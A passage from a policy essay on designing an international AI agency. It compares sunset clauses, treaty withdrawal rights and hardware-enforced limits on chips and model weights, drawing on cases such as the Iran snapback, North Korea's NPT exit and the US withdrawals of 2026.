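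The right to use it also had an end date. On 18 October 2025 resolution 2231 would expire, and the sanctions would stay lifted for good. With a thirty-day countdown, a government had to give notice by about 18 September. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) and Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, describe most of what happened:

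- On 28 August, France, Germany and Britain notified the Council. They said that Iran had more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to extend the deal if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.
- On 8 September, South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the resolution needed to keep the sanctions lifted.
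- On 10 September, the IAEA's head announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections. It set Iran no deadlines, and the three governments apparently did not think it was enough.
- On 19 September, four members voted for South Korea's resolution, nine voted against and two abstained. It needed nine votes in favour, so its opponents did not even need a veto.
- On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same count.
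- On the night of 27 September, the thirty days ran out and the sanctions returned.

Russia's representative told the Council that "there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) argued on behalf of China, Iran and Russia that the three European governments had no standing to use the snapback, because they had stopped keeping their own promises under the deal and had not completed its dispute procedure. On this view, resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. Britain's ambassador had answered that a participant only needed to notify the Council of a breach it believed to be significant.

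The British reading is closer to the resolution's wording, but the argument about standing isn't frivolous. When the United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the attempt, including France, Germany and Britain, which said the United States was no longer a participant. Their own case is stronger because they had stayed in the deal.

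The snapback restored the sanctions without giving Russia and China a chance to veto them, but the Council still had to approve a new panel of experts to monitor them. It never did, according to Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The related sanctions committee had no chair a year later. The dispute also delayed the choice of leaders for the Council's other committees by a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). The panel's mandate then came up for an ordinary renewal in September 2026, and Russia and China vetoed it. If an AI treaty restores restrictions automatically, it should also restore the inspectors and their budget without another vote.

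Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, uses the term "trigger termination" for a provision that lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Its designers must decide who can use it, what that party must believe or prove, and how long the change takes. Galbraith thought it worthwhile to let a single state act in Iran's case, but recommended a higher threshold in most others. The trigger could, for example, require the agreement of two permanent members or a majority of the Council. If a single government could use such a trigger in an AI agency, it could easily do so to harass a rival.

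### Giving up an expiry date in 1995

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for a term of 25 years. The United States and the Soviet Union had proposed a permanent treaty, but Italy and some other countries did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever while five states kept theirs. At the end of the term, a conference would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but it could not end the treaty immediately.

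In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted stronger reviews every five years and a programme for disarmament, including a test ban by 1996 and talks on banning the production of material for bombs. The conference also called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The test ban has never come into force, the talks have produced no treaty, and the Middle East has no such zone. Review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 failed to agree on a final document. Many non-nuclear states, Egypt among the most persistent, say they gave up their best leverage for promises the nuclear powers did not keep.

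They are largely right about the promises, but they may overstate the leverage. More than a hundred of the 178 members had already sponsored an indefinite extension, enough to win a vote. The others could have threatened to break the consensus, but few of them wanted to end a treaty that also restrained their neighbours. A series of 25-year terms, which some had suggested, would at least have given them another chance to bargain in 2020.

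Smaller states in an AI treaty could ask other parties to keep their promises before agreeing to drop an expiry date. For example, if the leading developers had promised them access to safe AI systems, the first extension could last only five years unless an independent auditor confirmed that they had that access.

### Intelsat's temporary terms

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought uses as its model, shows how an interim agreement can reduce a leading state's power. In 1964 the United States was far ahead in satellites and rockets. Comsat, the company representing it, received about 61% of the votes and managed the system. Other governments accepted this partly because the terms were temporary and a conference on permanent ones was due in 1969.

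The negotiations took about two years. The permanent agreement came into force in 1973. It capped any member's vote on the board at 40%, created an assembly of states, and led to Comsat's gradual replacement as manager. The old terms stayed in force until the new agreement took effect, so the United States could have stalled. But it wanted a single worldwide system, Intelsat had grown to more than sixty members, and European countries were developing their own satellites.

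Forethought also calls its treaty an interim arrangement, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The draft doesn't specify who appoints the committee, or what happens if the deadline passes without a deal. If the interim terms continue, the United States can keep its 52% by refusing to agree to anything else. If they lapse, nobody has clear authority over the model weights.

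Partners in an AGI project may lose bargaining power over time, whereas Intelsat's other members gained it as they became more capable during the interim agreement. Five years after AGI, the country with day-to-day control of the project may need its partners less than it did at the start. The partners could protect themselves by writing the permanent terms into the first treaty as a default. For example, a 40% cap on any country's vote could take effect on the deadline unless two thirds of the founders agreed otherwise.

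### Intervals and the pace of AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, it would grow as follows between one decision and the next:

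| Interval | Where it appears | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Emergency orders in the MIRI draft | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | EU sanctions on named Russians until 2026 | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 12 months | Many UN sanctions in civil wars | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 3 years | Review conference in the MIRI draft | 10 | 1,000 times |
| 5 years | Forethought's permanent terms, counted from AGI | 17 | 100,000 times |

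The last rows are not reliable forecasts, since the tasks are mostly about software and the trend could change. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the MIRI draft, which would ban the large training runs behind much of this progress. A review every three years might be frequent enough if the ban worked, although more efficient training methods could still make the limits obsolete. Forethought's project would keep building more capable AI, so a long interval is a more serious weakness there.

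Making every renewal interval short would also be a mistake, because renewals can take up much of governments' time. The EU's governments spent most of September 2026 arguing over a handful of names. An AI treaty could instead let technical limits expire every year, give the inspectors' wider powers a term of three or four years, and leave the basic obligations in place for longer. It could also require an early vote after a measurable event, such as a test showing that developers can train a model of a given ability with a third of the computation previously needed.

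### Racing towards the end date

A fixed expiry date lets governments prepare for a mandate to end. Scher and colleagues think a halt to superintelligence development might have to last for decades. If the halt were due to end after ten years, a government that expected no renewal would have reason to stockpile chips, train engineers and plan data centres before it ended. Its rivals would see the preparations and begin their own, which would make renewal less likely.

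Something similar happened with battleships. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited them until the end of 1936, and Japan made clear in 1934 that it would not accept the limits after that. It was already designing the Yamato, whose displacement was to be nearly twice the treaty limit of 35,000 tons, and began building it in 1937. Japan's ambitions caused the naval race, and a treaty without an end date might only have led Japan to break its promises earlier, but knowing the date helped it plan.

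Much of the problem disappears if the expiry date applies to the agency's discretionary powers and not to the ban. The agency's authority to track researchers or demand company secrets could lapse while states remained bound not to train dangerous models. Basic monitoring would have to last as long as the ban, to avoid repeating what happened with North Korea, where the Security Council failed to renew the panel that monitored its sanctions while the sanctions stayed in force.

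If the ban itself must expire, members could vote on renewal two years before it ends, while inspectors can still count everybody's chips. Early notice would give other governments time to negotiate or prepare, though it did not save the naval treaties. The treaty could also require fewer votes to keep an existing rule than to adopt a new one, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for chips whose rules expire.

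It may be impossible to get a permanent agreement anyway. Galbraith argues that governments with doubts about a measure are more willing to accept it if they know they can end it later. So someone who thinks a lapse could be catastrophic may still prefer a ten-year halt if the United States or China would refuse to sign a permanent one.

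## The right to withdraw

A right to withdraw lets a single government end the agency's authority over it without anyone's permission, whereas a sunset clause ends a power only if enough members refuse to renew it. When a member leaves, the agency may lose money, experts and access to data centres, so it has a reason to treat its members fairly.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to a declining organisation. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Managers may listen more carefully to people they could lose, so a right to leave can strengthen complaints. But it can also remove the best critics. When the most demanding customers of Nigeria's railways switched to lorries, the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest. Losing them did not force the railways to improve,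 because the state kept the railways running anyway.

In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that governments that expect to lose votes ask for an exit clause as insurance. In their model, membership is worth θ to a weak state, and the majority can adopt policies that harm that state by x. If the state can leave freely, it does so once x exceeds θ, so a majority that wants to keep it must hold x at or below θ. The model has no penalty for leaving, but one is easy to add. If the penalty is c, the majority can raise x to θ + c before the state leaves. A state that gains 10 from membership and faces a penalty of 15 for leaving will tolerate harm of up to 25, which can leave it worse off than if it had never joined.

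Daßler and colleagues found that, among organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that need unanimity. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the clauses restrained anybody. Their effect is hard to measure because a clause that worked perfectly would never be used.

The opposite worry is that a right to withdraw mostly helps powerful states. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the Universal Postal Union over rules that made it cheap to post small parcels from China. The other members revised the rules, and the United States stayed. The same threat from a small state such as Laos would have had much less effect.

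In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Countries whose power was declining were more likely to leave, and about half of those that left later returned. Governments carry out only about one in ten threats to withdraw, but when a powerful state does leave, others are more likely to follow. After Britain left the UN's industrial development organisation in 2012, eight more countries left within five years.

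### What the clauses require

| Treaty | Notice | Reasons | Duties that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | A statement of the "extraordinary events" that endanger the state's supreme interests | None stated |
| WTO agreement | Six months | None | None stated |
| EU, Article 50 | Two years, unless a deal takes effect sooner or all governments agree to extend | None | Whatever a withdrawal agreement contains |
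| Scher and colleagues | Twelve months | Extraordinary events, but no duty to explain them | Loss of larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment; exposure to force |

A duty to give reasons does little to restrain a government, because the government decides whether events are extraordinary. The United States invoked a similar clause when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states.

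Duties that continue after a member withdraws can matter a great deal. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, while the court's prosecutor was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. The court's statute preserves some obligations that arose during membership, and the judges kept jurisdiction over crimes committed before the country withdrew. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. An AI treaty could likewise let investigators finish any case they opened before a member gave notice of withdrawal.

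### North Korea leaves twice

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but accepted full IAEA inspections only in 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites, after its board saw American satellite photographs of them. North Korea called the sites military and accused the agency of serving the United States. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

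The three-month notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. The special inspection was put off for years and never took place. The threat to leave had therefore protected North Korea from a well-founded demand, and the agency appears not to have demanded a special inspection from any country since.

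The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. Many governments rejected this argument, and the treaty's members have never settled whether the country is still bound. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

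The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let North Korea build up knowledge and equipment as a member and keep them when it left. An AI treaty that allowed this would be worse, because a government with a large stock of chips could begin a banned training run the day it left.

### What leaving cost Britain

Before its 2016 referendum, Britain used the possibility of leaving the EU to bargain with the other member governments. They offered to let it limit benefits for new migrants and to exempt it from the aim of "ever closer union". British voters chose to leave anyway, and the offer lapsed.

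Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave the EU, and left in January 2020 after three extensions. The deadline strengthened the EU's bargaining position, because without a deal British exporters would have immediately lost their access to the EU market, and every extension needed the consent of all 27 remaining governments. Britain agreed to pay its share of existing EU commitments, more than £30 billion, and to protect the rights of EU citizens already living in Britain.

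The economic loss was larger. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility assumes that productivity will eventually be 4% lower than it would have been inside the EU. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that output was 6% to 8% lower by 2025 than if Britain had stayed. Both figures depend on guessing how Britain would have done as a member, but few economists think the loss was small.

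In their book *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states leaving economic organisations suffer limited material losses on average, though investors trust them less and other governments become less willing to sign treaties with them. The losses are limited partly because governments tend to leave when they have little to lose. An AI inspectorate might be fairly easy to leave. An agency that supplied AI models and computing power would be harder to leave, as the EU is, because members' hospitals and companies would come to depend on it even if the treaty imposed no penalty.

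### The American withdrawals of 2026

The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the country joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid in full for the current year. The United States did not pay about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, and WHO had no way to collect the money.

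WHO had already begun to shrink. It cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, planned to cut nearly a quarter of its staff, and persuaded the remaining members to raise their mandatory dues by 20%. In September 2026 its head, Tedros, denied that it was in crisis and ruled out another wave of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). But four of the candidates to succeed him set out plans to reshape the organisation and reduce duplication, according to Arete News' *WHO leadership contenders urge major reform as fiscal crisis deepens* (2026).

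These are mostly cost cuts. The United States had complained that WHO mishandled COVID-19 and lacked independence from political influence, and shrinking WHO does not obviously make it more independent. Its members did adopt a pandemic treaty in May 2025, without the United States. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American absence may have made agreement easier. But negotiators had worked on the text for three years before the American delegation left, so the absence can explain only part of the result.

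On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026)). They include the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The break is smaller than it sounds, because the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note, only a handful of those are on the list. Some of the other bodies listed, such as the UN University, don't have states as members. The United States stayed in the UN, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

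American funding did not disappear everywhere either. The United States was still the UN's largest funder in 2025 (Schaefer 2026, *America Remained the UN's Largest Funder in 2025 Despite Deep Cuts*). *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson 2026) reports that American funding held up in fiscal 2025 for a commission that controls parasitic lampreys in the Great Lakes, but not for many other little-known bodies.

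No body on the January list appears to have changed its policies to win the United States back. The postal union could do so because Washington wanted something specific that other members could grant. The White House accused many of the 66 bodies of promoting "radical climate policies" and "global governance", and a climate panel can't address that complaint without giving up its work. The United States has continued to withdraw, leaving a European anti-corruption watchdog in September (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026)).

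### Staying in but doing less

A government can also stay a member and stop paying its dues. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. The rule doesn't apply to votes in the Security Council, so a permanent member in arrears keeps its veto. By early 2026 the United States owed more than $2 billion to the UN's regular budget.

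Withholding money has sometimes helped bring about reform at the UN. In the 1990s the United States ran up large arrears to the UN, and in 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million if the UN met a list of conditions. The next year the UN's members lowered the maximum share that any country pays from 25% to 22%. The recent arrears have contributed to another round of reform, called UN80, in which the UN has cut jobs and looked for duplicated work.

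A shortage of money hurts oversight bodies as well as the officials they oversee, as the UN's Ombudsperson found. An AI agency should collect the money for its auditors and complaint bodies several years in advance, so that a member angry with the secretariat doesn't end up cutting the funding of the people who supervise it.

Other governments keep paying but suspend their cooperation, as Iran did with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes. Russia did something similar in 2023 under New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia said it would respect the limits but refused inspections, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence until the treaty expired in February 2026. A member of an AI agency could likewise promise to obey the training limits while keeping inspectors out, so the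 agency's treaty should treat a long suspension as notice of withdrawal.

Opt-outs are more orderly, because a member negotiates them openly. Denmark has never had to adopt the euro, and it stayed out of EU defence policy until its voters ended that exemption in 2022. An opt-out is tolerable when it mostly affects the country that takes it. An AI treaty could perhaps let members opt out of tracking researchers, but exempting a member from the training limits would defeat the treaty's purpose.

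### Leaving under the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to spend its twelve months' notice helping the secretariat and council members ensure that it can't build dangerous AI afterwards. The state must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. If credible evidence later suggests that the state is trying to build superintelligence, the remaining members may still attack its data centres.

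Scher and colleagues admit that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They argue that a state that left in order to race would tempt others to follow, and that sanctions can do little against a determined government, as with North Korea. Disarming the state first should also make an attack less likely. A post by MIRI adds that departing members are an "outsized risk" because the coalition would hold most of the world's AI hardware.

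For most countries, exit on these terms is barely a check. If the agency treated South Korea unfairly, the Korean government could leave only by giving up its data centres and the factories that make much of its exports. It would then face the trade restrictions that MIRI recommends for outsiders. In Daßler and colleagues' model, c is very large for Korea, so the council could do it a great deal of harm before its threat to leave became believable.

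The clause may not bind the United States and China, the two countries that could do the most damage, though it does bind the countries that most need insurance. The draft doesn't suspend a council member's seat while that member is leaving, so for twelve months either power could veto the council's decisions, including approval of where its own chips should go. If it kept the chips, the other countries would have to accept this or attack a nuclear power.

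Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers a gentler clause that requires four months' notice. Finke worries that a country outside the treaty could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members bound for longer might fall behind. Finke also warns that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to cheat. If no outsider could catch up, though, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. Under general treaty law, a member would then normally need every other member's consent to leave, with narrow exceptions such as a fundamental change of circumstances.

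Four months may be too short to collect chips from hundreds of sites, and someone who thinks one rogue project could kill everybody has good reason to prefer the stricter draft. But under that draft, exit can't count as a protection against abuse. One compromise would tie the terms of withdrawal to the agency's conduct. If an independent tribunal found that the agency had seriously mistreated a member, that member could leave with enough chips to run existing AI models. Inspectors from another organisation would monitor the chips, and the ban on dangerous training would still apply. This would give the agency a reason not to mistreat Korea without giving Korea a chance to race to train dangerous models.

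Scher and colleagues mention two tougher barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. Members could keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving them. Either barrier would make leaving about as hard for the United States and China as for South Korea.

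## Limits built into chips and model weights

Voting rules, courts and audits restrain a government only if its officials obey them. Some researchers would therefore build a few limits into AI chips and into the encryption that protects a model's weights. For example, if chips worked only while several governments kept approving them, a state that left a treaty or ignored its court would soon lose the use of its data centres.

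### A lock on every chip

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can count computations and block work that breaks its rules. If somebody opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secret keys inside. The mechanism could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

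Governments would change the rules by sending a software update. Each approving state has a private key, which it uses to sign updates, and every guarantee processor stores the matching public keys, which can check a signature but can't create one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out the check as a short program:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the update, which would change if anybody altered a single character.
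2. It tests each signature against that fingerprint and the stored public keys. It ignores signatures from anyone who isn't on the list, and counts each state once.
3. If it finds at least k valid signatures, it accepts the update. Otherwise the old rules stay in force.

If an update needs six of nine signatures, one with five real signatures and a forged sixth would fail on every chip, including those in the forger's own data centres. Anyone who learned to forge signatures reliably could change the rules on every chip, so the same paper recommends signature methods that quantum computers are not expected to break.

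### Whose signatures count

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every major power must sign each new rule, so the most risk-tolerant power sets the limit. If three powers want to cap training runs at 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations respectively, the chips will probably enforce the highest cap, because the power that wants it can refuse to sign anything stricter.

A k-of-n vote removes that veto but exposes each state to a hostile coalition. The danger is greater than in an ordinary council because a software update can also change who may sign later updates. Under a six-of-nine rule, six governments could delete the other three's keys, and every chip that installed the update would ignore those three from then on. Requiring all nine signatures for any change to the list of signers would prevent this, and it is technically possible because different kinds of update can require different numbers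 of signatures.

### Rules that expire

A company that disliked a stricter limit could keep running the old software, because a signature requirement doesn't make anyone install an update. Each version would therefore expire after a set time, such as three months, and the chip would then lock. Expiry also solves a more basic problem that Petrie and colleagues point out: a chip's owner controls what reaches it and can block any order to stop. The owner can't forge permission to continue, so Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch.

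Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group extend the old rules, because a holdout could otherwise threaten to let every chip lock. The threat would be most dangerous from a state that had secretly found a way around the lock, because its chips would keep running while everyone else's stopped.

Extensions could also let a government evade new rules. Suppose one signature is enough to extend the old rules, and five governments have just agreed on a stricter limit. One of them could secretly sign an extension and install it in a few of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. If an extension needs three signatures, three governments would have to conspire to do this. But in a group of only three approvers, any two could withhold an extension to extract concessions from the third.

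A government's chips could also prove to other governments which version the chips are running, though a cheating government might claim that some had been lost in transit. As another remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers every signature and never signs two conflicting versions. This approach still needs research.

### Permissions that nobody can withdraw

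Some computing could stay legal whatever the governments decided. A chip whose rules had expired would fall back on a baseline that always allowed small clusters, or models already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. A hospital could go on using an approved model while governments argued, so a government blocking agreement would have less leverage. A state might also accept majority voting more readily if the worst outcome was the baseline rather than a data centre that had stopped working. But governments could not reliably fix a mistake in a baseline they had no power to change, and a model approved as safe might turn out to be dangerous years later.

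Another way to protect owners is a ratchet, which lets the rules loosen but never tighten. The easiest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, because owners will then install only those that give them more freedom. No later majority could add surveillance or new restrictions, but nobody could respond to a new danger or force owners to fix a security flaw either. A ratchet therefore works best if the rules start out strict. For example, after a serious accident, governments might ban nearly all large computations on the new chips and then permit them one kind at a time. Even this could fail if better algorithms made computations below the original limit dangerous.

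### If the host country seizes the data centre

Under Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, which might take over the data centres once the project had built AGI. To guard against this, the plan proposes kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding members can use, and encrypted model weights that can be unlocked only if two thirds of the founders agree.

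A kill switch could stop the machines within moments, but American troops could block the signal by cutting the cables first. An expiring permission would be safer, because the machines would stop unless it was renewed. The plan also doesn't settle whether one founder may shut them down alone. If so, any of the nine could halt the project to win an unrelated dispute, but if all must agree, the United States could block its own punishment.

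Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the plan, says the United States might reject shared switches altogether. As a fallback, it proposes that each founder own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only that share. That would make a seizure less rewarding, but the United States would keep its own chips. An older proposal, *Taking control* (2023), gives the kill switch to the international body itself, which would help against a reckless company but not against the agency's own head.

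For the weights, Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method of splitting a secret number so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it. The secret would normally be the short key that decrypts the weights. For example, if the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it, the holders could receive the heights of the line y = 7 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point is not enough, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require six of nine holders, a curve of degree five replaces the line, because it takes six points to determine such a curve. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, so that even five shares reveal nothing about the secret.

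If the United States seized the stored weights, it would hold one share and need five more to unlock the model. Any four founders could keep the model locked, which protects them against a takeover but also lets them deny everyone else access. Splitting the weights also lets partners take part in the project without each receiving a usable copy of the technology, a benefit raised in a discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*.

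Divided weights protect a model much better in storage than in use. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that even secure computing systems decrypt data when a computation needs it. If the model was running when the troops arrived, they might be able to extract it from the chips. Once six founders have rebuilt the key, anyone who copies it no longer needs their help. To prevent such copying, the founders would have to combine their shares inside sealed hardware, so this safeguard also depends on something like flexHEG.

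| Device | What the other founders could do after a seizure | What the host might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with three-month rules | Refuse to sign new ones | Up to three months of use, or more if it can break the enclosures |
| Shared kill switches | Stop the machines | Working machines, if it blocks the signal |
| Separately owned chips | Destroy their own | Its own chips |
| Divided weights | Withhold their shares | Any copy already decrypted |

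Three months is a long time for a hostile government to control a working AGI. The founders could shorten the period to a week, but operators would then need new permission every week, and a brief diplomatic dispute could shut everything down.

### What the lock can't do

Nobody has built hardware to the standard this plan requires. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that national governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although the cost per chip is uncertain. A government might also tamper with chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in a thousand, which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. By the same arithmetic, the chance for a batch of 100 is about 10%. Large-scale secret training would take many doctored chips, but one might be enough to steal a model.

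Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. A back door in one processor would then be useless by itself, but both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

Rules against abuse are also hard to express in code. A processor can enforce a limit on the number of operations, but "no rule may put one state at a disadvantage" has no agreed technical meaning. A speed limit on chips with a certain memory design might look neutral but severely harm a single country's manufacturer. A processor cannot always identify misuse either, because a search for flaws in a computer system may look the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

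Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state secretly learning to break the lock on a very large number of chips. That state could then refuse to sign any change to the rules and train what it liked while its rivals remained bound. Even the possibility might keep major states from joining. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported how their owners had used them, without enforcing limits, because the other side could respond as soon as it detected cheating. That would give up the main attraction of a lock, which is that it stops even a government that no longer cares about being caught.

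### Progress by 2026

Development has been slow. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecast apparently written in early 2026, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. It found no flexHEG projects still active at the time of writing, though a few start-ups were working on tamper protection. It estimates that fully tamper-proof chips could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037, given ample money and help from chip makers. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple, who worked on the original design, call for a publicly backed research programme to speed this up.

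Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty mechanisms and found that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and recommends hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as the IAEA's seals do. Such hardware is much easier to build than hardware that nobody can open. But somebody then has to inspect it for tampering and somebody else has to act on the report, which brings back the delays and vetoes that built-in limits were supposed to avoid.

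*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is adoption rather than engineering. Both views are partly right, because governments can't adopt a lock that doesn't exist and chip makers have little reason to develop one that nobody requires.

Locks built into new chips do nothing to control existing ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to become the weakest point of any agreement as dangerous training needs less computing power. For known sites, their last resort is to cut the electricity, which requires no new technology but does require someone at the site who will carry out the order.

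### Locks compared with officials

A working lock on chips would have advantages over a court or an inspectorate. No government could disable it by blocking appointments, as the United States did to the WTO's Appellate Body. If a government left the treaty, its chips' permission to run would expire on a date it could not change.

Officials still hold the signing keys, and a president can order an official to sign or refuse. Deadlock among them could do more damage than deadlock at the WTO, because it might switch off computers rather than just delay a ruling. The lock also works the same way whether or not the officials have good reasons. Kadi could ask judges whether there was any evidence against him, but a laboratory with locked chips would have to persuade enough governments to sign.

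Petrie and colleagues describe chip licences that are valid if any one of several authorities signs them. An AI agency could give its tribunal a key to sign these licences for developers that win their cases, so the judges could restart the chips even if the agency's head ignored their judgment. The key should work only for the computing at issue in the case, because a thief could otherwise use it to unlock much more.
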